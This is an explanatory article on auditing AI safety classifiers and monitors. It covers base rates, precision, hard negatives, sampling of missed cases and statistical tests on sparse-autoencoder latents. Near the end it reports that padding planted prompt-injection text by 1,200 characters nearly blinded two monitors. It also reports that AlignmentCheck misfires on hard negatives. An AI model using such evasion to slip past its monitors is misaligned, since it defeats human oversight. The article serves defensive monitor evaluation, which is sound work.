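The 7.6% also depends on which safe sessions are in the test. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary safe sessions but 39% of the hard negatives, the safe sessions that resemble attacks. The overall false-positive rate is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind is:

**f = share of hard negatives × their false-positive rate + share of ordinary cases × their false-positive rate**

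Hard negatives made up 27% of the safe test sessions. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 11.7% if none of the safe sessions were hard negatives and 3.9% if all of them were. Making attacks about three times rarer would cause the same drop in precision.

The right share of hard negatives to assume depends on where the detector will run. If they made up only 1% of safe sessions in a company's traffic, precision would be about 11.5%, close to the figure with none. A security firm's ordinary work looks suspicious, so its share might be much higher and its precision lower.

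*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends testing deepfake defences on scenarios instead of single clips, matching each attack to a similar harmless interaction, and reporting precision at an explicit base rate. The matching and the explicit base rate are both sensible, but the matched interactions are hard negatives, which are easier to mistake for attacks than ordinary calls are. Precision calculated from them alone would probably be lower than precision on ordinary calls.

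### What companies have published about real traffic

The formula needs a base rate, and most tests don't provide one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most pre-release evaluations offer little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because they generally cover too little, don't represent real use, and are recognisable as tests.

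A few companies have published rates from real traffic. The table's figures for users and messages are OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. Its figures for conversations come from the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and The Decoder reports them separately for each kind of distortion.

| What the figure counts | Weekly users | Messages | Conversations |
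|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | |
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | | | 0.08% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's value judgements | | | 0.05% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's actions | | | 0.02% |

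None of these figures is a rate of unsafe answers. OpenAI counts signs of distress whether or not ChatGPT responded well. Anthropic counts a conversation as having severe potential if an AI could shape the user's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that the user's judgement is fundamentally compromised, even if no harm is confirmed.

The base rate also depends on the unit. The rate of possible psychosis or mania is seven times higher per user than per message, so an auditor whose monitor flags messages needs the per-message rate. The base rate varies with how severe a case must be to count, too. The Decoder reports that milder distortion potential occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70, compared with one in 1,300 for the most common severe kind. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a feature like B would have a precision of 22–29% for the mild cases and 1.5% for the severe ones. In practice,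 the ratio would probably be lower for mild cases because they should be harder to tell from ordinary conversations.

Published rates also rely on detectors that make mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the cases, and that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In the running example, someone who counted the conversations containing B would put the base rate at 3.1% instead of 0.1%.

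Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied the behaviour of models instead of users in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A GPT-5 model judged the replies for 19 kinds of problem, such as hateful content or lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates in real ChatGPT traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

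The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so a single base rate for "unsafe" would hide large differences. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is impressive for such old data, but an auditor who estimated a base rate of 0.1%, give or take a factor of 11, could only say that B's precision was between 0.2% and 18%. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of problem most relevant to agents, which WildChat hardly covers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's use of such simulations before releasing a model.

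Enforcement figures cannot replace a base rate. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In an earlier edition of the same page, it reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. These figures cover violations of any Anthropic policy, including its rules on supported regions, and Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts alongside them. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or a campaign against one kind of violation.

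### Why missed cases are hard to count

Measuring precision takes fairly little work, because an auditor only has to read flagged cases. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations containing B, about 20 would be unsafe, giving a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1% for the precision.

The hit rate is much harder to measure, because it depends on the unsafe cases that nobody flagged. In the running example, 400 of the 969,430 conversations without B are unsafe, or about one in 2,400. An auditor who reads 1,000 of these conversations at random has a 66% chance of finding no unsafe ones.

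Finding no unsafe cases in a random sample proves very little. If the sample has n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 cases that is 0.3%, or about 2,900 missed conversations, so B's hit rate could be anything from 17% to 100%. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic when they note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

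Reviewers' mistakes make this worse, as they do when people rate rare concepts. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of safe conversations as unsafe, they would add about ten false cases to the sample of 1,000. Scaled up, that would be about 9,700 false cases, over 20 times the true number of missed cases.

### Sampling by score band

An auditor can find more of the missed cases by reading more where they are likely to be. This requires a second score, such as the output of another classifier. The auditor divides the unflagged conversations into bands by score, reads a random sample from each band, and scales the results back up:

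**estimated missed cases = sum over bands of (unsafe cases found × band size ÷ number read)**

Suppose a second classifier puts 20,000 of the 969,430 conversations in a high band, and that band holds 380 of the 400 missed cases. The auditor reads 500 conversations from each band. In the high band, each conversation read stands for 40, and the auditor should find nine or ten unsafe ones. If the auditor finds ten, the estimate for that band is 400 unsafe conversations, with a 95% interval from about 220 to 730. After reading the same number of conversations from the simple random sample, the auditor would most likely have found no unsafe ones.

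The scaling is essential because the auditor deliberately oversampled the band with the most unsafe conversations. Applying the sample's 1% unsafe rate (10 of 1,000) to all 969,430 conversations would give about 9,700 missed cases, but ignoring the oversampling in this way is a form of base-rate neglect.

Sampling by band still leaves the low band poorly measured. With only 20 unsafe conversations among 949,430, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none, but finding none is compatible with up to about 5,700 missed cases. That limit is higher than the 2,900 from the simple random sample because the auditor has read fewer low-scoring conversations. If one of the 500 does turn out to be unsafe, it represents about 1,900 conversations and dominates the estimate. Reporting each band separately therefore seems better than giving only a total. An auditor can use the high band to show that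 a monitor misses many cases, but has to read a great many low-band conversations to show that it misses few.

### Converting probabilities to a new base rate

Many classifiers output a probability. If developers train one on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, its probabilities apply to a world where half of all cases are unsafe. The correction works in odds:

**odds in traffic = classifier's odds × (odds of the class in traffic ÷ odds of the class in the training data)**

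With balanced training data and a base rate of 0.1%, this means dividing the odds by 999, so an output of 95% becomes 2%. A conversation is as likely to be unsafe as safe only when the classifier outputs 99.9%.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes this correction for logistic regression. Political scientists studying rare events such as wars can sensibly collect data on every war but only a small sample of the far more numerous cases of peace. The correction changes only the regression's constant. In the running example, the auditor subtracts the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9, from the constant.

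If the base rate in traffic is unknown, a method from Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker (2002) estimates it from unlabelled cases. It adjusts the classifier's probabilities to fit a guessed base rate, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

This can go badly wrong when a class is rare. For a classifier that uses only feature B, the method in effect finds the base rate that explains how often B occurs. In the running example, B occurs in 3.06% of conversations, which gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But if B's false-positive rate in traffic were 3.5% instead of 3%, the estimate would be almost 1%, nearly ten times too high. If it were 2.5%, the estimate would be zero. The estimate changes this much because an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate is five times the base rate.

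Even with a known base rate, the conversion fails if the safe or unsafe cases in traffic differ from those in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless records in the AgentDojo benchmark, but 31% of the safe records in AgentDrift, which include hard negatives. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 32% with the error rates from AgentDojo and 5.4% with those from AgentDrift.

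Conversion also cannot fix a bad ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the cases. The text-reading detector that raised no false alarms on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.999 there but only 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is about as good as guessing. It seems to have learned quirks of the synthetic data. For example, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training records but only 5% of the attacked ones.

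Moving the threshold without labels has similar limits, because it lets an auditor control the number of alerts but not how many of them are right. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the logistic regression on kinds of work it had not seen in training, it flagged 50–72% of safe sessions. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions, so that the model raised as many alerts as before, lowered this to 22–31%. The same procedure cut the neural network's hit rate to 12–27% at a base rate of 2%.

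Finally, the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, and at low base rates the ones that matter most are extremely close to 100%. A balanced test set of 2,000 cases is far too small to tell whether an output of 99.9% should have been 99%. After conversion, 99.9% becomes a 50% chance that the conversation is unsafe, and 99% becomes 9%.

### How people judge a positive result

Even when all these numbers are right, reviewers have to interpret them correctly. The best-known test of this skill is a breast cancer screening problem that the physician David Eddy discussed in 1982. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with round numbers. In it, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Eddy reported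 that about 95 out of 100 physicians, given slightly different figures, put the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer near 75%.

One common mistake is to give the hit rate, 80%, as the answer. Another is to subtract the false-positive rate from it, which gives 70%. This difference is a reasonable measure for choosing features, but it is not the probability that a flagged case is unsafe. For feature B, the same mistakes would give 60% and 57%, while the correct answer is 2%.

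The problem gets easier with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined population. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) found that participants reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when given percentages and 46% when given natural frequencies.

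Later research confirmed that the format helps but found lower success rates. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that, on average, people answered correctly 4% of the time with percentages and 24% of the time with natural frequencies.

The benefit of using counts comes from keeping them all in one population, so writing "one in 1,000" instead of "0.1%" is not enough. "B occurs in 60 out of 100 unsafe conversations and 3 out of 100 safe ones" uses counts but omits the base rate. This version includes it: "Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are unsafe, and 60 of those contain B. Of the 99,900 safe ones, 2,997 contain it." The reader can then see that 60 of the 3,057 flagged conversations are unsafe.

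### An experiment with AI advice

Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to advice from an AI whose training data misrepresent the base rates. They recruited 48 adults in the UK and analysed the answers of 46, most of whom had little medical or AI expertise. The participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. They knew that colds were extremely common and that dengue was "very rare" in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases reported.

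Each participant judged 60 patients with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of all three diseases, and 60 with advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected the patients so that each model was right exactly half the time. Differences in the results therefore don't come from one model being visibly more accurate.

| | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
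|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy model, participants mostly kept their own answers, even when its advice would have helped. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some noticed the model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it. Reviewers could likewise stop relying on a monitor if they find that 98% of its flags are false, though the experiment did not test this.

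People could still be influenced by advice they ignored. Compared with the effect of the balanced model's advice, the dengue-heavy model's advice doubled the odds that participants would answer dengue rather than a cold. Over the trials, participants using the dengue-heavy model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice for each patient. With the balanced model, dengue and flu answers became less common over time. The researchers conclude that biased advice can strengthen base-rate neglect and balanced advice can reduce it. The analysis of changes over time is exploratory because they added it after registering their plans, and they acknowledge that anchoring on the AI's answers could explain part of the pattern.

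They also report little base-rate neglect about dengue at the start because participants chose it less often than a cold, but this is a generous standard. Their regression implies that participants chose dengue for roughly a quarter of patients before receiving advice, although they had just read that it was extremely rare and the symptoms did not clearly point to it. However, patients in the balanced condition were spread evenly across the three diseases, so someone who followed the stated base rates and almost always answered "cold" would have got about two-thirds of them wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to skewed advice than about how well they use base rates.

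Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, but this advice needs some care when harms are rare. A third of their balanced model's cases were dengue, far more than a doctor in Europe would see, and the model looked unbiased only in comparison with one whose cases were nearly all dengue. A safety classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations is similarly skewed. Reviewers who see its probabilities without an adjustment for the real base rate could come to expect far more unsafe conversations than there are.

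## Which corrections should an auditor of a safety classifier apply?

Measures computed only from hit rate and false-positive rate don't change when a class becomes rarer, so an auditor can carry them over from a test sample to live traffic. But they barely reflect the false alarms that far outnumber correct detections when a class is rare. If B's false-positive rate rose from 3% to 4%, the difference between its hit rate and false-positive rate would fall only from 0.57 to 0.56. In the million invented conversations, that increase would add 9,990 false alarms, about 17 for every unsafe conversation that B finds. Precision would fall by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, but each precision figure holds for only one base rate.

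Some scores for concept labels also neglect base rates. In tests from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, balanced accuracy and AUROC hardly fell for rare concepts, even when half of the marks were wrong.

An auditor doesn't have to choose one kind of measure for everything, because the right one depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable measure | Required correction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
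| What do unsafe conversations look like? | Hit rate compared with false-positive rate, with a sign | Shrink small counts and control false discoveries | The feature marks a topic or a style instead of harm |
| Which conversations should people review? | Precision, together with hit rate | Convert to the deployment base rate and test on hard negatives | The base rate is wrong or changes |
| What does the classifier respond to? | Change in its output when the feature is removed or strengthened | Count how often the change matters in traffic | The edit changes more than the feature, or other features compensate |

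These pairings are an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested them in an audit of a deployed safety classifier.

For detection, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, report the hit rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. They avoid the F-measure because it depends on how common misuse is in the benchmark. The hit rate at a fixed false-positive rate carries over to other base rates, but the 10% limit is loose. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would raise 99,900 false alarms per million conversations, and its precision could not exceed 1%. It seems better to base the limit on how many conversations people can review. A team that can read 1,000 flagged conversations in every million needs a false-positive rate of no more than about 0.1%.

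### A worked audit

Suppose a company asks an auditor which of an autoencoder's 65,536 latents, including features A to D, could help it find unsafe conversations in next quarter's traffic. The auditor expects a base rate of 0.1%, but past months varied enough that anything from 0.03% to 0.3% is plausible.

In the invented data, the auditor has labels for all 1,000 unsafe conversations and a random fifth of the safe ones (199,800). Unsafe conversations therefore make up 0.5% of the sample, five times their share of traffic. Real auditors seldom have every unsafe case. If they found their cases through the classifier they are auditing, the features it responds to will be over-represented among those cases, so the record should also state how each unsafe case was found.

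| Feature | Unsafe, with it | Safe, with it | Unsafe, without it | Safe, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 980 | 199,799 |
| B | 600 | 5,994 | 400 | 193,806 |
| C | 900 | 99,900 | 100 | 99,900 |
| D | 0 | 119,880 | 1,000 | 79,920 |

To rank the latents, the auditor can apply the simple shrinkage from drug-safety work to the likelihood ratio:

**shrunken ratio = (unsafe conversations with the feature + 1) ÷ (all unsafe conversations × false-positive rate + 1)**

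The denominator is one plus the number of unsafe conversations that would contain the feature if it were as common among them as among safe ones. Adding more safe conversations of the same kind barely changes the ratio. Its logarithm is positive for features that suggest danger and negative for those that suggest safety. Both components are well established, but this combination is an inference.

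| Feature | Hit rate (95% interval) | False-positive rate (95% interval) | Shrunken ratio | Logarithm, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% (1.3–3.1%) | 0.0005% (0.0001–0.003%) | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| B | 60% (57–63%) | 3% (2.9–3.1%) | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| C | 90% (88–92%) | 50% (49.8–50.2%) | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0% (0–0.4%) | 60% (59.8–60.2%) | 0.002 | −9.2 |

Without shrinkage, A's ratio would be about 4,000 and would depend on a single safe conversation. Only five safe conversations in the full data contain A, so a random fifth of the data has a 33% chance of missing all of them, which would make the ratio infinite. In that case, the shrunken ratio would only rise from 20.9 to 21.

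A latent seen only once, in an unsafe conversation, has a shrunken ratio of 2.0, which is still slightly above C's. The auditor therefore also needs to check whether an association could be due to chance.

### False discoveries among 65,536 latents

For each latent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the chance of getting a table of counts at least as lopsided if the latent and the class were unrelated. Even if no latent were related to safety, accepting every p-value below 5% could produce up to about 3,300 false discoveries. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of latents would remove nearly all the false discoveries, but also many real ones.

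The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a compromise in 1995, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents that the auditor accepts. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with

**i × 5% ÷ 65,536**

The auditor finds the last rank at which the p-value is within this limit, and accepts that latent and all those before it. Suppose this is rank 400, where the limit is 0.0003. About 20 of 65,536 unrelated latents would have p-values that small by chance, which is 5% of the 400 accepted. Features A to D pass easily. The latent seen once has a p-value of 0.005 and fails.

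The 5% applies to the list of 400 as a whole. If the auditor picks the 20 latents with the highest lift, more than 5% of those may well be false discoveries, because small counts produce extreme lifts. The procedure also assumes that the p-values are independent or, roughly, that they tend to rise and fall together. Latents overlap in complicated ways that may not meet this condition, so the true share of false discoveries in the full list could be somewhat higher than 5%.

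*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different method that accounts for the overlap. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if a classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its knockoff. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 of 512 latents for judging the sentiment of film reviews.

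Failing the test does not prove that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, as Enkhbayar concludes they do. A latent with a real but weak signal can fail, and so can one that duplicates another. The guarantee also depends on approximating the latents with bell curves, which fit poorly when latents are usually zero. For rare harms, the choice of latents is a bigger problem. The 512 tested were the most active of 32,768, and a latent like A would not have been among them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this step may miss rare but important features.

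### From the sample to deployment

The odds rule converts the two rates into precision at each plausible base rate.

| Feature | Precision at 0.03% | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 80% | 92% |
| B | 0.6% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| C | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.54% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the uncertainty in B's precision comes from the base rate, but small counts add at least as much uncertainty to A's precision as the base rate does. At a base rate of 0.1%, A's precision could be anywhere from 41% to 96% across the interval for its false-positive rate alone.

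Next, the auditor collects 2,000 hard negatives, which are harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, such as questions from security researchers and chemistry students. Suppose A appears in none of them, B in 600 and D in 40. B is only twice as common in unsafe conversations as in hard negatives, so it mostly detects the subject. If hard negatives make up 5% of safe traffic, they account for half of B's false alarms. At a security firm where they make up half of safe traffic, B's precision would fall to about 0.4%.

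An auditor who includes saliency scores has to record their background data. A description such as "SHAP, measured against 1,000 random conversations from traffic" is enough for a reader to know what the scores are relative to.

The final step is to retest the shortlisted features on fresh data, preferably from later weeks and different users. Shortlisted features tend to look better than they are, because some got there partly by chance. If the auditor retests the 400 accepted latents and keeps those with a p-value below 5% in the same direction, only about one of the 20 false discoveries should survive. Rechecking precision takes little reading, since the auditor only needs to read new conversations that contain the feature.

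The results could then fit into a short report:

We expect about 1,000 unsafe conversations per million, though there could be as few as 300 or as many as 3,000. The figures below assume 1,000 and come from 1,000 unsafe conversations and a random sample of 199,800 safe ones. About 25 conversations per million contain feature A, and about 20 of these are unsafe, though the number of safe ones could be anywhere from 1 to 28. Reviewers should read them all, because they may share a rare kind of harm. About 30,570 contain B, and 600 of these are unsafe. B can serve as a first filter, but 98% of the conversations it selects are safe, and it appears in 30% of harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. About 500,400 contain C, and 900 of these are unsafe. That is one in 556, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so C is nearly useless alone. About 599,400 contain D. We found no unsafe ones among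 them, but there could be up to four. Reviewers can leave these until last. We have not tested whether the classifier uses any of these features.

B is useful as a first filter because it raises the odds before a second check. Among conversations with B, 2% are unsafe. If another detector with a likelihood ratio of 20 also flags one of these conversations, the chance that the conversation is unsafe rises to 29%. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which they won't if both respond to the same subject.

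D might help in a similar way. Setting aside every conversation with D would raise the base rate in the rest from 0.1% to 0.25%. Whether that also improves B's precision depends on how often B and D occur together in safe conversations, and counts for single features don't include this.

### Testing what the classifier uses

An auditor can find out what a classifier responds to by removing or strengthening a feature and checking whether the output changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of this process. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false. The method keeps patterns that pass Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, have a large enough odds ratio, and meet both criteria again on held-out data. GPT-4o then rewrites texts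 to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and another model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

On a dataset of online comments, all ten patterns affected both toxicity classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, although one failed a stricter test on BERT that removed only that pattern. Association predicted effects less reliably on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. There, nine of ten patterns affected BERT, six affected RoBERTa, and one with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither.

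None of the 13 patterns tested on sentiment classifiers had an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the label measures. The finding is limited because the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment. They presumably replaced one positive wording with another, and a classifier that relies on positive words in general would hardly react to that.

Many rewrites removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each pattern. The method also cannot test topic or style, which are hard to write as an expression.

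The same study shows a weakness of ranking by lift. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight demographic identities annotated in the data. The patterns from the full method covered six of the eight. The insults really were associated with toxicity, but they filled the list, so it omitted the words most likely to cause unfair false alarms.

Removing a latent means setting its activation to zero and letting the rest of the model run. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from natural text generally cannot determine the effect of such an edit. Two models can give identical outputs for every text in a sample and still respond differently to an edit that causes internal activity that no text in the sample caused.

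The model's gradients supply the missing information:

**predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit × gradient of the output)**

The gradient method needs only one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested it on four language models with tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. When they switched off single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones. The gradient method also has a limited range, and most of its predictions were off by more than half when the researchers strengthened latents to five times their highest observed activation.

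A removal test can also miss a feature that the model does use. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a latent across the whole image lowered the classifier's score for the correct aircraft by an average of only 0.098, apparently because many latents share the evidence. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) switched off fifteen latents that responded to particular names in GPT-2 small, and the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. More selective latents tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This correlation comes from one small model and one artificial task, but it is another reason not to treat a strong association as evidence of use.

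A strong effect also doesn't show how often a feature matters. In the linear classifier from the section on saliency, A has the largest weight, but only 25 conversations in a million contain it. An auditor could estimate a feature's practical importance by removing it from a random sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged in live traffic. Suppose the classifier flags 5,000 conversations, 3,000 of them contain B, and removing B reverses the flag in 40% of those. Removing B then reverses 1,200 of the 5,000 flags, or 24%. This step is an inference that none of these studies tested.

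Such tests may be especially worthwhile when a class is rare. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, argue that a model has too little information about what defines a small class, so it relies more on accidental cues. They find and remove these cues using counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an input would alter the model's prediction.

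### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 2% sounds bad, but it may be good enough if missing a case costs far more than checking one. Reviewing a flagged case pays off when

**precision > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)**

Munigety works through an example with assumed costs for a customer-service system, $50 for a miss and $0.42 for a false alarm. The required precision is 0.83%, which B meets at a base rate of 0.1%. Per million conversations, reviewing B's flags would avoid $30,000 in losses and cost about $12,600 in false alarms, provided that reviewers recognise every unsafe conversation. At a base rate of 0.03%, the reviews would avoid only $9,000 in losses, less than the false alarms would cost. The break-even base rate is about 0.04%, which lies within the auditor's plausible range.

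The formula is less helpful for catastrophic harms. If a miss costs $100,000, the required precision is 0.0004%, and even reading conversations at random would pay off. The number of reviewers then limits how many conversations can be read, and precision determines which ones they should read first.

### Unknown and shifting base rates

The base rate is often unknown, and it can jump if attackers discover a new technique. This is the main reason to report precision for a range of base rates, along with the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, so that anyone can recalculate precision later.

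Attackers can also lower a classifier's hit rate. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that attackers had planted in agents' records. The hit rate fell from 77% to 3% for their logistic regression and from 68% to zero for their neural network, though they did not test whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agents. Ordinary changes, such as new tools, can raise the false-positive rate. When they hid the names of all the tools that the agents used, as if every tool were new, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Neither base-rate corrections nor skew-insensitive measures can fix these problems, so the auditor has to measure both rates again on recent local traffic.

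### Does rebalancing do harm?

Medical statisticians object to balancing training data because it distorts a model's probabilities. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared uncorrected logistic regression with versions trained after removing common cases, duplicating rare ones or creating synthetic rare ones. All three corrections made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, and none improved AUROC. The corrections did improve the balance between hit rate and false-positive rate, but moving the threshold had a similar effect.

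A more recent example is *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, which attributes its models' overestimates of risk to aggressive imbalance correction. The reported errors imply that the predicted odds of death were roughly three to seven times too high, although the test set contained only 13 deaths.

The objection is convincing for training, at least when people will read the probabilities. It does not apply to an audit sample with extra unsafe cases, because the auditor uses that sample to measure hit rates and false-positive rates, not to train a model. The auditor should still ask how the developers trained the classifier. If they balanced the training data and did not adjust the classifier's probabilities afterwards, those probabilities need converting before anyone relies on them.

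### What guidance asks for

Official guidance is at an early stage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are only beginning to develop. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says much the same about consistent practices for evaluation. Another NIST publication recommends statistical models that measure the uncertainty of test results more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 language models. These statistical methods address sampling error but not differences in base rate.

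A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpretation of results and adversarial testing of safeguards from its scope. It therefore does not cover working out how many alarms a classifier will raise in practice, which is a matter of interpretation.

Laboratories publish detectors built from associations. For each language, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) selects latents that are active much more often in toxic texts than in clean ones, and uses them directly as detectors on held-out data. Anyone using such a detector elsewhere needs its hit rate and false-positive rate.

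Ho and colleagues want tests of deepfake defences to report precision at an explicit base rate, the share of attacks stopped before the victim complies, and the share of harmless interactions that go ahead undisturbed. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated base rates, describing the mix of safe cases behind each figure, and giving separate false-positive rates for ordinary and difficult safe cases. They suggest base rates such as 1% to 10%. For the most serious problems, OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates between 0.01% and 0.08% per message or conversation, so an auditor of such harms would have to extend that range downwards about a hundredfold.
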